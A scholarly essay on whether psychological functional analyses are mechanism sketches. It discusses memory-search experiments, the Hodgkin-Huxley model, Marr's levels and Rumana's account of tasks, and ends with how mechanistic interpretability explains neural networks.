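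The two models fitted people's choices about equally well but made different predictions about what happens inside a person before a choice. For example, an unusual object might closely match one remembered example but be far from the average. Mack, Preston and Love used each model to calculate how strongly every object should match what the person had in memory. They then compared these values with patterns of brain activity they had recorded while people made their decisions. The patterns agreed better with the exemplar model.

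Knowledge of the brain clearly helped to decide between functional analyses in this case, although the researchers had to assume that brain activity would reflect the strength of the match. The brain might also carry a signal that rises and falls with this strength but not use that signal to make the choice. To rule that out, researchers would need to alter the signal and see whether people's choices changed.

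Povich relies on studies of this kind when he calls ALCOVE a mechanism sketch. He thinks that if researchers can link a model's quantities to brain activity, the model already describes parts of a mechanism, even if it leaves out most of their structure.

But evidence from the brain can support a model without becoming part of what the model describes. Povich himself notes in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology* that researchers can turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually one without changing it. For example, Mack, Preston and Love's test of the exemplar model added no neurons to it. Similarly, a detective might use a fingerprint to learn that a burglar came in through the window, but the fingerprint is not part of the explanation of how he got in.

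*Functional Analysis and the Autonomy of Psychology* draws a related distinction between the autonomy of psychological explanation and the autonomy of psychological discovery. When researchers use brain scans to choose between two models, that counts against the autonomy of discovery. To reach a conclusion about explanation, Povich also needs the claim that the quantities in the model stand for parts of the brain. He shares Piccinini and Craver's broad notion of a part, which requires only robust detection. The scans make it more likely that the exemplar model's quantities stand for such parts, but one correlation is not enough to establish this.

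### How far can better behavioural experiments go?

Two models that fit one set of results equally well may not fit another equally well. For instance, psychologists could look for objects that the exemplar and prototype models would put in different categories, and ask people to sort those objects.

Townsend himself argued in 1990 that better experiments can distinguish many serial models from parallel ones. One approach is to slow each comparison separately, perhaps by making the digits harder to tell apart. Suppose we can add 20 milliseconds to either of two comparisons. In a serial search, slowing both adds 40 milliseconds, but if the comparisons run independently at the same time and normally take equally long, slowing both adds only 20 because the delays overlap. Sternberg's original results could not have shown this difference, since he varied only the number of comparisons.

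The test doesn't exclude the model in which people divide a fixed capacity among the comparisons. If two dishes each need 20 minutes more work, a cook finishes 40 minutes later whether she makes them one after the other or switches between them. To tell these models apart, psychologists would need some sign of when each comparison finishes, and even this would not help if the comparison times were exponentially distributed. They might find a behavioural test that works, but they can't assume in advance that there is one.

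Behaviour can decide between analyses when they predict different response times, errors or effects of changing the task, and when nobody has proposed a comparably simple rival that predicts the same results. Barrett is right that psychologists can sometimes accept an analysis on these grounds without knowing anything about neurons. For example, we can confidently reject the idea that people remember a short list of words by their meaning alone. But if two analyses predict the same behaviour in every experiment, behavioural evidence cannot decide between them, even if they describe different processes inside the person. Neuroscience might then be the only way to find out which is true.

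## Must a good explanation include structural detail?

Even if psychologists established beyond doubt how people search a short list in memory, mechanists would call the analysis a sketch until someone described the parts that do the searching. Calling it a sketch implies that the extra detail would improve it. But no usable explanation includes everything, so mechanists have to say which details a good explanation can leave out.

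### The model-to-mechanism requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, set a minimum standard for models in cognitive and systems neuroscience. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies between those variables, mathematical or otherwise, correspond to causal relations among the components. They see no reason to exempt the rest of cognitive science.

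One of the models they examine shows what the requirement excludes. Povich describes the experiments behind it, in which people moved both index fingers from side to side in time with a metronome. They could move them in phase, with both fingers pointing inwards and then outwards, or out of phase, with both pointing left and then right. When people started out of phase and the metronome sped up, they reached a rate at which they switched to moving in phase without meaning to. In 1985 the physicist Hermann Haken and two colleagues described this with an equation for ϕ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

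dϕ/dt = −*a* sin ϕ − 2*b* sin 2ϕ

The ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. Both sines are zero when the fingers are in phase (ϕ = 0) and when they are out of phase (ϕ = π), so either pattern can continue. But a small deviation from π shrinks only if *b*/*a* is greater than 1/4. Below that value the deviation grows, and only the in-phase pattern is stable.

The equation fits what people do very well, but Kaplan and Craver still regard it as only a description, because its terms don't stand for parts of the nervous system or for anything those parts do. Mechanists call such a model "phenomenal". In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) calls the most important kind of phenomenal model a "global model", a single principle that links a system's inputs to its outputs and treats everything in between as a black box.

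A model can meet the requirement by revealing some details of the mechanism without revealing all of them, as Siegel and Craver (2023) point out in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. However, Kaplan also wrote in 2011 that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Critics have attributed a similar view to Craver, who denies holding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that he has always allowed modellers to omit details for good practical reasons. This is only a partial defence, because someone who leaves out details to save time may still think that a better explanation would include them.

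Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller answer in 2020, arguing that only *relevant* details improve an explanation. Relevance depends on what we want to explain, which they state as a contrast, such as why a clock runs slow rather than keeping time. A complete explanation of how a system produces something would include all the factors relevant to the contrast and no others. For the slow clock, the length of the pendulum is relevant and the paint on the case is not. If we wanted to explain why the clock had faded on one side, the paint would be relevant instead.

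This shows that mechanists don't want a model of every molecule, but they still have to say how far down the relevant details go. On Craver's usual test, which Povich reports while noting that it has problems, a part is relevant if we can change what the whole does by changing the part, and change what the part does by changing what the whole does. A protein in a nerve cell may pass this test, and so may a single amino acid in the protein, since replacing it can alter how the cell responds. Unless something limits how far down the test applies, "all the relevant details" could include nearly all the details.

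### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

Philosophers have tested these ideas mainly on the model of the action potential that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. An action potential is the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Hodgkin and Huxley studied it in the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre wide enough to hold electrodes. They held the voltage across the membrane at a series of fixed values and measured the current at each. They also replaced sodium in the surrounding seawater, which let them work out how much of the current sodium and potassium ions each carried.

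Their main equation gives the total current *I* across the membrane:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *g*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *g*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *g*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

*V* is the voltage and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, so the first term is the current that charges the membrane. The next two terms are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak of other ions. Each of these currents equals a conductance, which measures how easily the ions can cross, multiplied by the difference between the voltage and the value at which that current would stop. *n*, *m* and *h* range from 0 to 1 and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available, and they change at rates that depend on the voltage.

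When a stimulus raises the voltage enough, *m* rises quickly and sodium flows in. This raises the voltage further, which raises *m* further, so the voltage shoots up. Meanwhile *h* falls and *n* rises, but more slowly. The fall in *h* shuts off the sodium current, and the rise in *n* lets potassium flow out, which brings the voltage back down. Hodgkin and Huxley calculated from their equations that the pulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2.

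In 2006 Craver nevertheless presented the model as a description, not an explanation. His complaint mainly concerns *n*, *m* and *h*. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers and the rates to fit their measurements, and noted that a fifth or sixth power of *n* might have fitted slightly better but was not worth the complication. They suggested that four particles might have to move into place before potassium could cross, but warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for this. Biologists had not yet identified the channels that let the ions through. So the equations describe how the conductances change with voltage, but not what in the membrane makes them change.

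Marcel Weber disagrees with Craver because he thinks the explanation comes from the laws of physics in the model, such as the one relating current to voltage and conductance. Arnon Levy disagrees because he thinks Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left out the molecules so that they could explain the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of very many small events in its membrane.

Craver and Levy can both be right if they are explaining different things. The voltage falls again so soon because the sodium current shuts off and potassium flows out, and Hodgkin and Huxley had good evidence for both currents in 1952. That explanation doesn't need details of the sodium channel's structure. But their model doesn't explain why sodium crosses more easily when the voltage rises. Explaining that requires the charged, corkscrew-shaped part of the sodium channel, which biologists described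 decades later.

The case gives only limited support to functional analysis. The model leaves out the channels' structure, but it still describes a membrane that stores charge and has ions on both sides. Those are facts about parts, so a mechanist can accept the model as an abstract mechanistic explanation.

### Explaining more by leaving things out

In 2013 Levy and Bechtel argued that biologists often leave out details to show how a mechanism is organised. One of their examples is a pattern that Uri Alon and his colleagues had found in gene regulation networks, in which gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when the products of both X and Y are present. If the signal that activates X is brief, it ends before enough of Y's product has built up to switch on Z, whereas a longer signal gives Y's product time to accumulate. The cell therefore doesn't respond to brief signals,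 which may be accidental.

Three points and three arrows are enough to show this, provided we know that Y's product builds up slowly and that Z needs both. Listing the proteins in a particular bacterium would not help us understand why the pattern filters out brief signals. Levy and Bechtel count such explanations as mechanistic. But the diagram gives no sizes, shapes or locations, and apart from its labels it looks much like the box-and-arrow models that Piccinini and Craver call sketches. If the diagram fully explains why the pattern filters out brief signals, a box-and-arrow model in psychology might also be a complete explanation.

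Mazviita Chirimuuta went further in 2014 and argued that some models in neuroscience explain without being mechanistic at all. Her main example concerns cells in the visual cortex that respond strongly to a bar at one angle, such as a vertical bar. According to an early theory, each cell simply adds up its inputs from an earlier stage of the visual system. But if researchers lay a horizontal bar over the vertical one, the cell responds less, although on that theory its inputs should be the same. In 1992 David Heeger proposed that neighbouring cells divide each other's responses:

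*R*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ / (σ² + Σ*E*ⱼ)

*E*ᵢ is the response that cell *i* would give on its own, the sum covers all the cells in the neighbourhood, and σ² is a constant. Suppose σ² is 1 and only the cell for vertical bars is active, with a response of 10. The formula gives 10/11, or about 0.91. If a horizontal bar makes another cell also respond with 10, the first cell's result falls to 10/21, or about 0.48.

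Neuroscientists have since found the same computation in many other circuits, some of which probably carry it out through different biological processes. They call it a "canonical neural computation". Chirimuuta holds that we understand why cells perform it by seeing how it helps them transmit information efficiently, and that this doesn't require a detailed account of the biology. She also denies that more biological detail always makes such models better.

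Her argument is convincing about the purpose of the computation. A description of how nerve cells produce a pulse doesn't tell us what the pulse is for, either. But mechanists can reply that the computation's purpose is separate from how the cells perform it. If we ask how a horizontal bar weakens the response to a vertical one, Heeger's formula helps because it represents the influence of neighbouring cells, which are parts of the mechanism.

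Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, also describes an explanation that she thinks the mechanists can't accommodate. Some nerve cells can fire very slowly when their input only just exceeds the threshold, and speed up smoothly as it increases, though they use different sets of channels to do this. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of such cells all reduce to one simple equation near the threshold. Ross argues that this reduction explains why such different cells behave alike. The reduction shows that the differences don't matter, which a detailed model of any one cell would not do. Mechanists can reply that the currents through the channels still explain why a given cell fires as it does. But psychologists also want to explain what people with different brains have in common, so they may have a similar reason to leave out the differences.

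### Woodward and Rescorla on interventions

The philosopher James Woodward explains when we can leave out lower-level detail. On his "interventionist" theory, one thing causes another if we could change the second by intervening on the first, and we explain an outcome by saying how it would have differed if its causes had been different. We can do this without mentioning the parts. For example, the pressure of a gas in a sealed, rigid tank depends on its temperature. Speeding up all the molecules raises the temperature and therefore the pressure, but once the temperature is fixed, it makes no difference to the pressure which molecules move quickly and which slowly. Woodward says that the lower-level facts are then irrelevant *conditional on* the higher-level ones.

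Craver and Kaplan need this kind of stopping point. Given the same conductances at every moment, an axon would produce the same pulse whatever its channels were made of, so someone explaining the pulse can stop at the conductances. Whether psychologists can stop in the same way is an empirical question. If the time a person takes to search a list depends only on the number of items and the time per comparison, it doesn't matter which neurons store the items. But if some neurons tire faster than others and this slows the search, the number of items and the usual time per comparison are not enough to explain the search time.

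Michael Rescorla applies the interventionist theory to psychology. He imagines a bridge that collapses under any weight over 5,000 kilograms, and a load of 8,356 kilograms that brings it down. To explain the collapse, we gain nothing by giving the exact weight instead of saying that it exceeded the limit. His main psychological examples are Bayesian models of perception, in which the visual system combines an image with assumptions about what is likely. A shaded disc may look like a bump or a dent depending on where the light comes from, and people tend to assume that it comes from above. If *e* is the image, *s* the shape and θ the direction of the light, the model says that

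*p*(*s*, θ | *e*) ∝ *p*(*e* | *s*, θ) *p*(*s*) *p*(θ)

The last term represents the assumption about light. In 2004 Wendy Adams and her colleagues changed this assumption by letting people feel shapes that were consistent with light coming from a different direction. Afterwards the same images looked different to them. Rescorla takes experiments like this to show that the assumption helps to explain what people see, even if we don't know which neurons carry it. He also counts some facts about the brain's visual area V5 as explanatory, because stimulating certain cells there changes how fast things seem to move.

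### How mechanists reply

Siegel and Craver think that Woodward and Rescorla are attacking a view that Craver and Kaplan do not hold. Mechanists accept causal histories as well as constitutive explanations, and they apply the model-to-mechanism requirement only to constitutive ones. In Siegel and Craver's example, a girl heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The law *pV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, helps to explain why the balloon popped, because heating the gas made it expand. But explaining why gases expand when heated requires describing the molecules, because the law only restates that fact in mathematical form.

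Likewise, the Bayesian model can help explain why a man sees a bump, in terms of the image and his assumption about the light, but not why his visual system follows Bayes' rule. Siegel and Craver add that neuroscientists are looking for the answer in how cells adjust to common features of the environment.

This is a good reply to the charge that mechanists must reject every explanation that leaves out a mechanism. It also shows that Rescorla's argument gives Cummins little support. Functional analysis explains capacities, and Rescorla treats it as a different kind of explanation from the ones he defends. Even if a man's assumption about light explains what he saw, a list of simpler capacities may not explain how he is able to see.

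But Siegel and Craver make a concession that helps Cummins more. They discuss Woodward's example of network models that retrieve a whole memory from part of it. Such a model would be phenomenal if it only reproduced the inputs and outputs of memory. But if it represents how the mechanism is organised, they think it explains how the system works, though incompletely, even without the particular neural parts. By this standard, many functional analyses explain something. For example, the claim that people compare a digit with each remembered digit in turn describes what happens inside them between input and output, so it is explanatory if they really do this.

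Siegel and Craver point out that interventions alone can't tell us which parts are relevant to a capacity. A brain region may be active during remembering because it receives signals from the region responsible for it. Damage to a region may disturb memory because the tissue next to it swells, and stimulating it may work only because the activity spreads. So interventionists need an account of how parts contribute to what the whole does. Siegel and Craver admit that mechanists are still arguing over that account, and say they don't yet know how far Woodward's ideas about the right level of causal explanation will apply to it.

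In 2016, the mechanists Worth Boone and Piccinini defended abstraction. They argued that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation leaves things out, because picking out the components at one level means ignoring most of what goes on below it. Scientists also leave out details that vary between systems so that their explanations apply to all of them. Piccinini and Craver had already implied this by allowing an explanation to concentrate on the most relevant level. An explanation that omits detail is therefore not necessarily a sketch, and a mechanist who calls it one has to show that the omitted detail was relevant.

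### Does mechanism say too little or exclude too much?

Barrett's worry that everyone would be a mechanist also applies here, because if an account of three arrows between unnamed genes is mechanistic, it's hard to see what a functional analysis would have to lack to be non-mechanistic. In a related objection, Franklin-Hall argues that even the most developed mechanist accounts don't specify clearly enough which causal relations, parts and levels a good explanation must describe, so they fail to distinguish good mechanistic explanations from bad ones.

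Povich answers that even a broad notion of mechanism excludes aggregates, whose properties are simply the sums of their parts' properties. Stirring a salt solution doesn't change how much salt it contains, but we can't rearrange the parts of a heart and expect it to pump. This distinction is real, but it gives mechanists little reason to object to Cummins, who also thinks an analysis is worthless when it involves hardly any organisation. Many of the same analyses would meet both his standard and a broad standard for mechanisms.

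Rosenberg argues that there is an opposite danger. If scientists must trace every regularity to a physical mechanism, they will have to discard many that they now treat as explanations. For instance, people whose ancestors lived further from the equator tend to have lighter skin. But the relevant cause is ultraviolet light, which affects the body's supply of vitamin D and folate, and the Inuit are an exception because they get plenty of vitamin D from their food. Once we know this, we no longer need to mention the equator. Rosenberg suspects that we would also have to discard Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. In Germany in 1923, sellers refused the money that the government was printing and accepted only gold, silver or foreign notes, so the bad money went out of circulation instead. A mechanism that explained such cases would involve prices, banks and many individual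 choices, and we might no longer need the concept of "bad money" to explain them.

Losing the equator as an explanation seems harmless, since anyone looking for causes would prefer to cite ultraviolet light. Gresham's law is a better test, but Siegel and Craver's distinction gives a mechanist some reason to keep it as an explanation. If debasing a coin causes people to hoard older coins, a mechanist can cite the debasement to explain the hoarding without describing a mechanism. The mechanism is needed only to explain how debasement leads to hoarding in an economy.

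Mechanists seem able to take a middle position, in which an explanation of a capacity must describe some real organisation inside the system but is incomplete only if it omits something relevant to the contrast in question. This rules out the finger equation as an explanation of how people coordinate their hands, as well as any table that merely lists inputs and outputs, but it does not require every account of a nerve pulse to describe the shape of an ion channel.

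If we do this, though, we can no longer call a functional analysis a sketch without saying what it is supposed to explain. Rumana already concedes that an exhaustive search can completely explain why people answer "yes" no faster than "no". Similarly, if we ask why the child takes longer to multiply 27 by 14 than 27 by 10, her method may be the whole answer, because it requires an extra multiplication and an addition for 27 by 14. But if we ask why she can no longer do the sum after a head injury, we will probably have to describe her brain.

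Piccinini and Craver can still claim that functional analyses leave out structure and that some questions about a capacity require it, but it doesn't follow that adding structure would improve every answer. Functional explanation is then autonomous in explanatory force for some questions but not others. To restore the general thesis, Piccinini and Craver would have to show that any explanation of a capacity must also answer the questions about structure. Craver and Kaplan's standard of completeness doesn't show this, because it applies only after someone has chosen the contrast to be explained.

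## Is the task a system performs part of its mechanism?

So far the dispute has been about what functional analyses leave out. Some philosophers reply that mechanistic explanations leave out the problem the system solves and what counts as solving it, which functional explanations include. If they are right, we could not turn a functional analysis into a mechanistic explanation just by adding structural details, because even a full description of the parts would not mention the problem.

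### Why a cash register adds

Marr (1982) asked what we need to know to understand a supermarket cash register. We can find out how it adds by studying its wires and transistors. But why does it add the prices instead of multiplying them? Marr finds the answer in the rules that people intuitively accept for combining prices:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as buying the item.
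- The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Dividing the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
- Buying an item and then returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Marr says it is a theorem that these conditions define addition. He reads them as saying that the operation has a zero, that order and grouping don't matter, and that every number has an inverse. In that abstract form, they also allow a register that combines two prices *a* and *b* into the cube root of *a*³ + *b*³, which would charge about $1.26 for two $1 items. But the third condition, as Marr words it, excludes this register, because a shopper who paid for the items separately would pay $2. So addition is the right operation because of how people buy things.

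We could not learn from the inside of a cash register that it should add prices. If it multiplied them instead, so that items at $3 and $4 cost $12, an engineer could describe every part correctly without finding out that the register was charging the wrong amount.

Marr says the same about perception. We can't understand it by studying only neurons, just as we can't understand bird flight by studying only feathers, because the shapes of feathers and wings make sense only once we know some aerodynamics. This is a good reason to look beyond the bird to the air it flies in, but the air is physical too.

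The cash register example also helps Cummins less than it might seem to. A functional analysis of the register would describe how it adds the digits from right to left and carries when necessary. The rules of buying explain why the result is useful, but they are not among the steps.

### Egan's function-theoretic explanation

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) gives mathematical description a larger role. A "function-theoretic" explanation identifies a mathematical function that a system computes, and shows how computing it in the system's normal environment amounts to exercising the capacity being explained. For example, a Tunisian desert ant can find its way back to its nest from any point on its route. On one theory, it uses its own movements to compute the nest's direction and distance. An ant that has walked 3 metres east and 4 metres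 north needs to go 5 metres back towards the south-west. We can understand this sum without knowing anything about ants, and Egan thinks this is a large part of why it explains what the ant does.

On Egan's account, a system computes addition if we can match its physical states with numbers so that whenever it goes into the states matched with *n* and *m*, this causes it to go into the state matched with *n* + *m*.

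Egan argues that many such explanations do not meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's variables correspond to components. For example, people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. The brain seems to do this with a network that keeps track of the eyes' position by adding and subtracting signals from each movement. Only the state of the whole network represents the position, not any cell or group of cells within it, so the model's variable for position does not correspond to a component.

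A mechanist can answer that the network, the eye muscles and the cells that drive them are all components of the larger system that controls the eyes. Egan grants that the network's behaviour depends on how its parts interact, and that an account of this dependence would be mechanistic in an intuitive sense.

Egan's argument about mistakes is harder to answer. Suppose someone's hand overshoots a cup because their brain has miscalculated the distance. We can learn from a physical description which state followed which, but not that the brain miscalculated. Egan allows that neuroscientists can describe a mechanism as malfunctioning, but denies that this is enough to call its output a miscalculation. She concludes that even if function-theoretic explanations are mechanism sketches, some sketches do not get their explanatory force from mechanisms.

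But the mathematical function doesn't determine what counts as a mistake either. Imagine a calculator with an eight-digit display that shows 0 when someone adds 1 to 99,999,999. We could say that it computes addition and has made a mistake, or that it has correctly computed a different function, which matches addition for smaller totals and then starts again from zero. Both descriptions fit everything that happens inside the calculator, so to prefer the first we have to mention something else, such as what people use calculators for.

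### Why a computation works in this world

In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel (2014) look for this further fact in the environment. They think Egan's earlier work captured what a system computes, in Marr's sense, but neglected why the computation suits the task. Egan also requires facts about the environment in the 2017 chapter, so the two sides may now disagree mainly about emphasis.

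Their main example is seeing depth with two eyes. Because the eyes view an object from slightly different angles, the brain can use the difference between the two images to judge how far away the object is. First it has to work out which spots in the two images come from the same thing. With four spots in each image there are 16 possible pairs, and only four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed that the visual system pairs each spot with no more than one spot in the other image, and that it favours pairings in which the difference between the images changes smoothly almost everywhere.

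The method works because a point on a surface can be in only one place at a time, and because most objects have fairly smooth surfaces. If everything were covered in spikes, a brain could carry out the same computation but get the wrong pairs. So a description of the brain alone can't explain why the method succeeds.

Piccinini and Craver treat both the computational and the algorithmic level of Marr's scheme as sketches. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that a computational theory describes what a mechanism has to do, so it is not a sketch of the mechanism. They regard the task as "conceptually independent" of any mechanism that performs it, but they place the steps of an algorithm inside the mechanism. Functional analyses in psychology usually describe such steps, so this reply defends the statement of a problem against Piccinini and Craver much better than it defends the analysis of how people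 solve it. Still, Shagrir and Bechtel doubt that an algorithm is only a sketch, because it can describe all of a mechanism's operations without naming its parts.

### Rumana's account of tasks

Rumana argues that the task belongs to the functional analysis itself. Her example is Sternberg's experiment, in which people pulled one of two levers to show whether a digit had been on a list. The marks they saw were digits, the digits stood for numbers, and the instructions made one lever the correct response. None of these facts is about a participant's brain. If Sternberg had swapped the levers and one participant had not heard him say so, her brain could have worked exactly as before, but her answers would have been wrong.

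On Rumana's view, the marks and instructions do two things. They determine which response is correct, and they also cause the participant's response through her eyes, ears and brain. The correctness of a response can't itself act on her brain. So if she is nearly always right, something must explain why her responses line up with the correct ones. Rumana thinks a functional analysis explains this by matching steps in the task with steps in the participant:

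| In the task | In the participant |
|---|---|
| Marks form digits | She encodes the marks |
| The digits stand for numbers | She represents the numbers |
| The test number is or isn't on the list | She identifies whether it is on the list |
| This makes one of two statements true | She decides which statement to accept |
| Pulling the lever for that statement is correct | She pulls a lever |

The matching preserves structure, as the logarithmic lengths on a slide rule do:

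log(*x* × *y*) = log *x* + log *y*

We can multiply 2 by 3 and then find the length for 6, which is 0.778. Or we can find the lengths for 2 and 3, which are 0.301 and 0.477, and add them. Both methods give the same length. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism.

Rumana points out that preserving structure is not enough, because any chain of five steps maps onto any other. Sternberg's task would map equally well onto five falling dominoes. She therefore adds that each step in the participant must "register" the matching feature of the task. Psychologists usually leave this relation unexplained. Rumana suggests that a task constrains anything that performs it, and that a part of the mechanism registers a feature of the task by satisfying the constraints that feature imposes. For instance, someone who could not tell a 3 from an 8 would get some lists wrong, so something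 in a successful participant has to respond to the difference.

Rumana concludes that if a task, including which responses to it are correct, does not depend on the mechanisms that perform it, then functional analysis represents a relation that mechanistic explanation does not, and the two are different kinds of explanation. But if a task is only what some mechanism does, or what it has the function of doing, then this way of distinguishing the two kinds of explanation fails. She thinks that would be a strong reason to side with Piccinini and Craver. She favours the view that tasks are independent of mechanisms, but does not claim to have proved it.

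Even the conditional depends on her view of what functional analyses explain. Sternberg's most interesting finding was about response times. People would get the right answer whether they checked the whole list or stopped at a match, so we can't infer from the task which they do. Rumana accepts this and says that experiments add detail to an analysis that begins with the task. But then all the detail that made Sternberg's analysis informative concerns the participant. Some functional analyses also explain capacities that involve no correct response. For example, there is no correct size for Cummins's shrinking afterimage to appear.

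The argument also supports distinctness better than autonomy, because an explanation of how a task and a mechanism fit together depends on the mechanism. Rumana develops this idea in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* (2025) with the barn owl, which can turn its head in the dark to within one or two degrees of a sound. The owl compares when the sound reaches each ear, and the signal passes through ten working parts before it produces a movement. A simple robot could do the same task with two microphones and two motors. Rumana speculates that the owl needs more parts because the information has to pass through a small cluster of neurons that also serves other behaviour, and because the owl's brain can compress and expand the information only gradually.

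She distinguishes a description of how the owl's parts turn its head from an explanation of how parts arranged this way can do the task at all. A complete explanation of the owl's success needs both. She also says that an accurate functional analysis is a "sketch" of the second kind of explanation, though she leaves open whether filling it in would always improve it. So she agrees with Piccinini and Craver that functional analyses are sketches, but rejects their claim about what they are sketches of.

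### Does mechanistic explanation already look outward?

Mechanists can reply that they have never confined themselves to the inside of a system. In 2001 Craver distinguished constitutive explanation from contextual explanation, which explains what something does by its place in a larger mechanism. For example, we explain the heart's pumping contextually by describing how it moves blood around the body. In *Looking Down, Around, and Up* (2009), Bechtel argued that researchers have to look down at a mechanism's parts, around at their organisation and up at the mechanism's context.

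Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, apply this to Marr. They hold that a mechanism's wider environment determines which computations it needs to perform. Rusanen and Lappi, however, argue that the mechanistic approach, as it stands, does not provide a suitable model for explanations at Marr's computational level.

The reply works well for seeing depth, since surfaces and light are physical things that affect the eyes. It partly works for the cash register. We can treat the shop as a larger mechanism that includes customers who complain when the total is wrong, which helps to explain why shops use registers that add. But if the register overcharges someone by a cent and nobody notices, the total is still wrong. A description of what people in the shop do would leave out this error unless it also included the correct total.

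### Can a mechanism's function determine what is correct?

Mechanists could try to explain correctness in terms of functions. The blog post *Teleological Functions* (2021) describes three accounts of a component's function: the causal role it plays, the effect for which natural selection favoured it, or its contribution to a goal. On all three accounts, functions belong to mechanistic explanation, so a task would too if we could define it by functions.

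Defining a system's task by its causal role alone doesn't leave enough room for mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the task were whatever people's minds usually do with the question, 10 cents would be correct.

Natural selection accounts for the barn owl's task more easily than for the task in Sternberg's experiment. The owl's ancestors presumably survived partly by finding prey in the dark, whereas pulling levers in response to digits did not help human ancestors survive. A mechanist could say that selection favoured a general ability to follow instructions, and that Sternberg's instructions determine the particular task. Rumana doubts that such accounts will succeed, because philosophers have struggled for decades to use natural selection to explain even how a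 word or thought refers to an ordinary object.

Goals can explain why a new task matters to someone, but we have to decide whose goals count. A student who wanted to ruin Sternberg's experiment might pull the wrong lever on purpose. Her answers would be incorrect even though they served her goal. Sternberg's goals seem more relevant, since he wrote the instructions. If his goals are the ones that count, the task is independent of the student's mechanism but still depends on facts about a person. This independence may be enough to separate a functional analysis from a description of the student's brain, but not from a contextual explanation that also includes Sternberg.

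Rumana has to show that correctness depends on more than this. Arithmetic seems to help her, because $3 and $4 would make $7 even if every cashier and customer thought otherwise. But Hodgkin and Huxley also used arithmetic to describe a nerve cell, and nobody thinks numbers helped cause the pulse. She would probably answer that they used numbers to describe the mechanism, whereas in Sternberg's task facts about numbers are part of what makes an answer correct. For this reply to separate the two kinds of explanation, she needs to show that psychologists are explaining why people's answers are *correct*, and not only why people give them. She also needs a fuller account of registering, because Craver counts "encode" and "represent" as placeholders.

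Mechanists have to explain how facts about mechanisms, including people and their purposes, could determine which answer is correct. Their account has to work for tasks nobody has performed and for questions most people get wrong. Rumana agrees that the marks, the levers and the experimenter are all physical, so pointing out that a mechanism has surroundings does not answer her. She denies that describing them as physical things would include what makes an answer right.

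## What would show that a neural network implements an algorithm?

Nobody can yet point to the cells that hold 108 in a child's memory while she works out the rest of a sum, but engineers can look up every weight and record every activation in an artificial neural network. So if a functional analysis of a network is a sketch, the missing detail can't be something nobody has managed to measure. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the situation to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body. Such a biologist might still not understand how the body works. Physicists usually start with observations and look for mathematics to describe them, while people who study networks start with the mathematics and have to do experiments to find out what it does.

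A list of weights gives a network's structure but leaves out what happens, so it is not a mechanistic explanation. A detailed description of a camshaft's shape doesn't explain an engine for the same reason. A mechanism sketch describes what happens but leaves out the structure.

### What counts as structure in a network?

It is harder to say what counts as structure in a network than in a heart. One candidate is the chip that runs the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the hardware at Marr's level of implementation, together with the arithmetic that the weights specify. But an engineer can move a network to a different make of chip and get practically the same answers. We might mention the chip to explain why the network is slow, or why it made an error when a memory cell failed, but hardly ever to explain why it answers a sum with 12.

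Units and weights are a more natural choice, since units look like parts and weights specify how they connect. However, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that single units often have no clear function. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call "polysemanticity". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute this to the limited number of units, which forces a network to use the same unit for several purposes. Researchers can also look for circuits, but then they have to decide which units and connections belong together.

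Many researchers now look for directions in activation space instead. Suppose two units have activations of 1 and 2 in one run and 6 and 3 in another, and the next layer responds only to their sum. The sum is 3 in the first run and 9 in the second, and neither unit's activation determines it alone. To give the first run the second run's sum without changing the difference between the units, a researcher would set them to 4 and 5, values that neither unit had in either run. If we plot the two activations as a point on a graph, the sum increases along a diagonal. Changing from the original axes to diagonal ones is a rotation, and researchers can do the same with hundreds of units.

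A direction is a pattern in the units' activity rather than a part in the way that a camshaft is, and the weights of the next layer determine whether anything responds to it. Piccinini and Craver's broad notion of a component probably includes directions. But Weiskopf's complaint that this notion is too broad applies here, since even two units have infinitely many directions.

### What makes interpretability "mechanistic"?

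Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for these patterns, but they don't agree on how to define their field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Their definition doesn't require the resulting algorithmic description to mention parts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more, defining the field as the study of explanations that are "model-level", "ontic", "causal-mechanistic" and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not a larger system that uses it, such as a chatbot that can search the web. An ontic explanation refers to real entities, so it could not include anything like the infinitely fast links in Hummel and Biederman's model of object recognition. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from beginning to end without unexplained gaps.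 A mechanism sketch has gaps by definition, so under this condition it would not be a mechanistic explanation.

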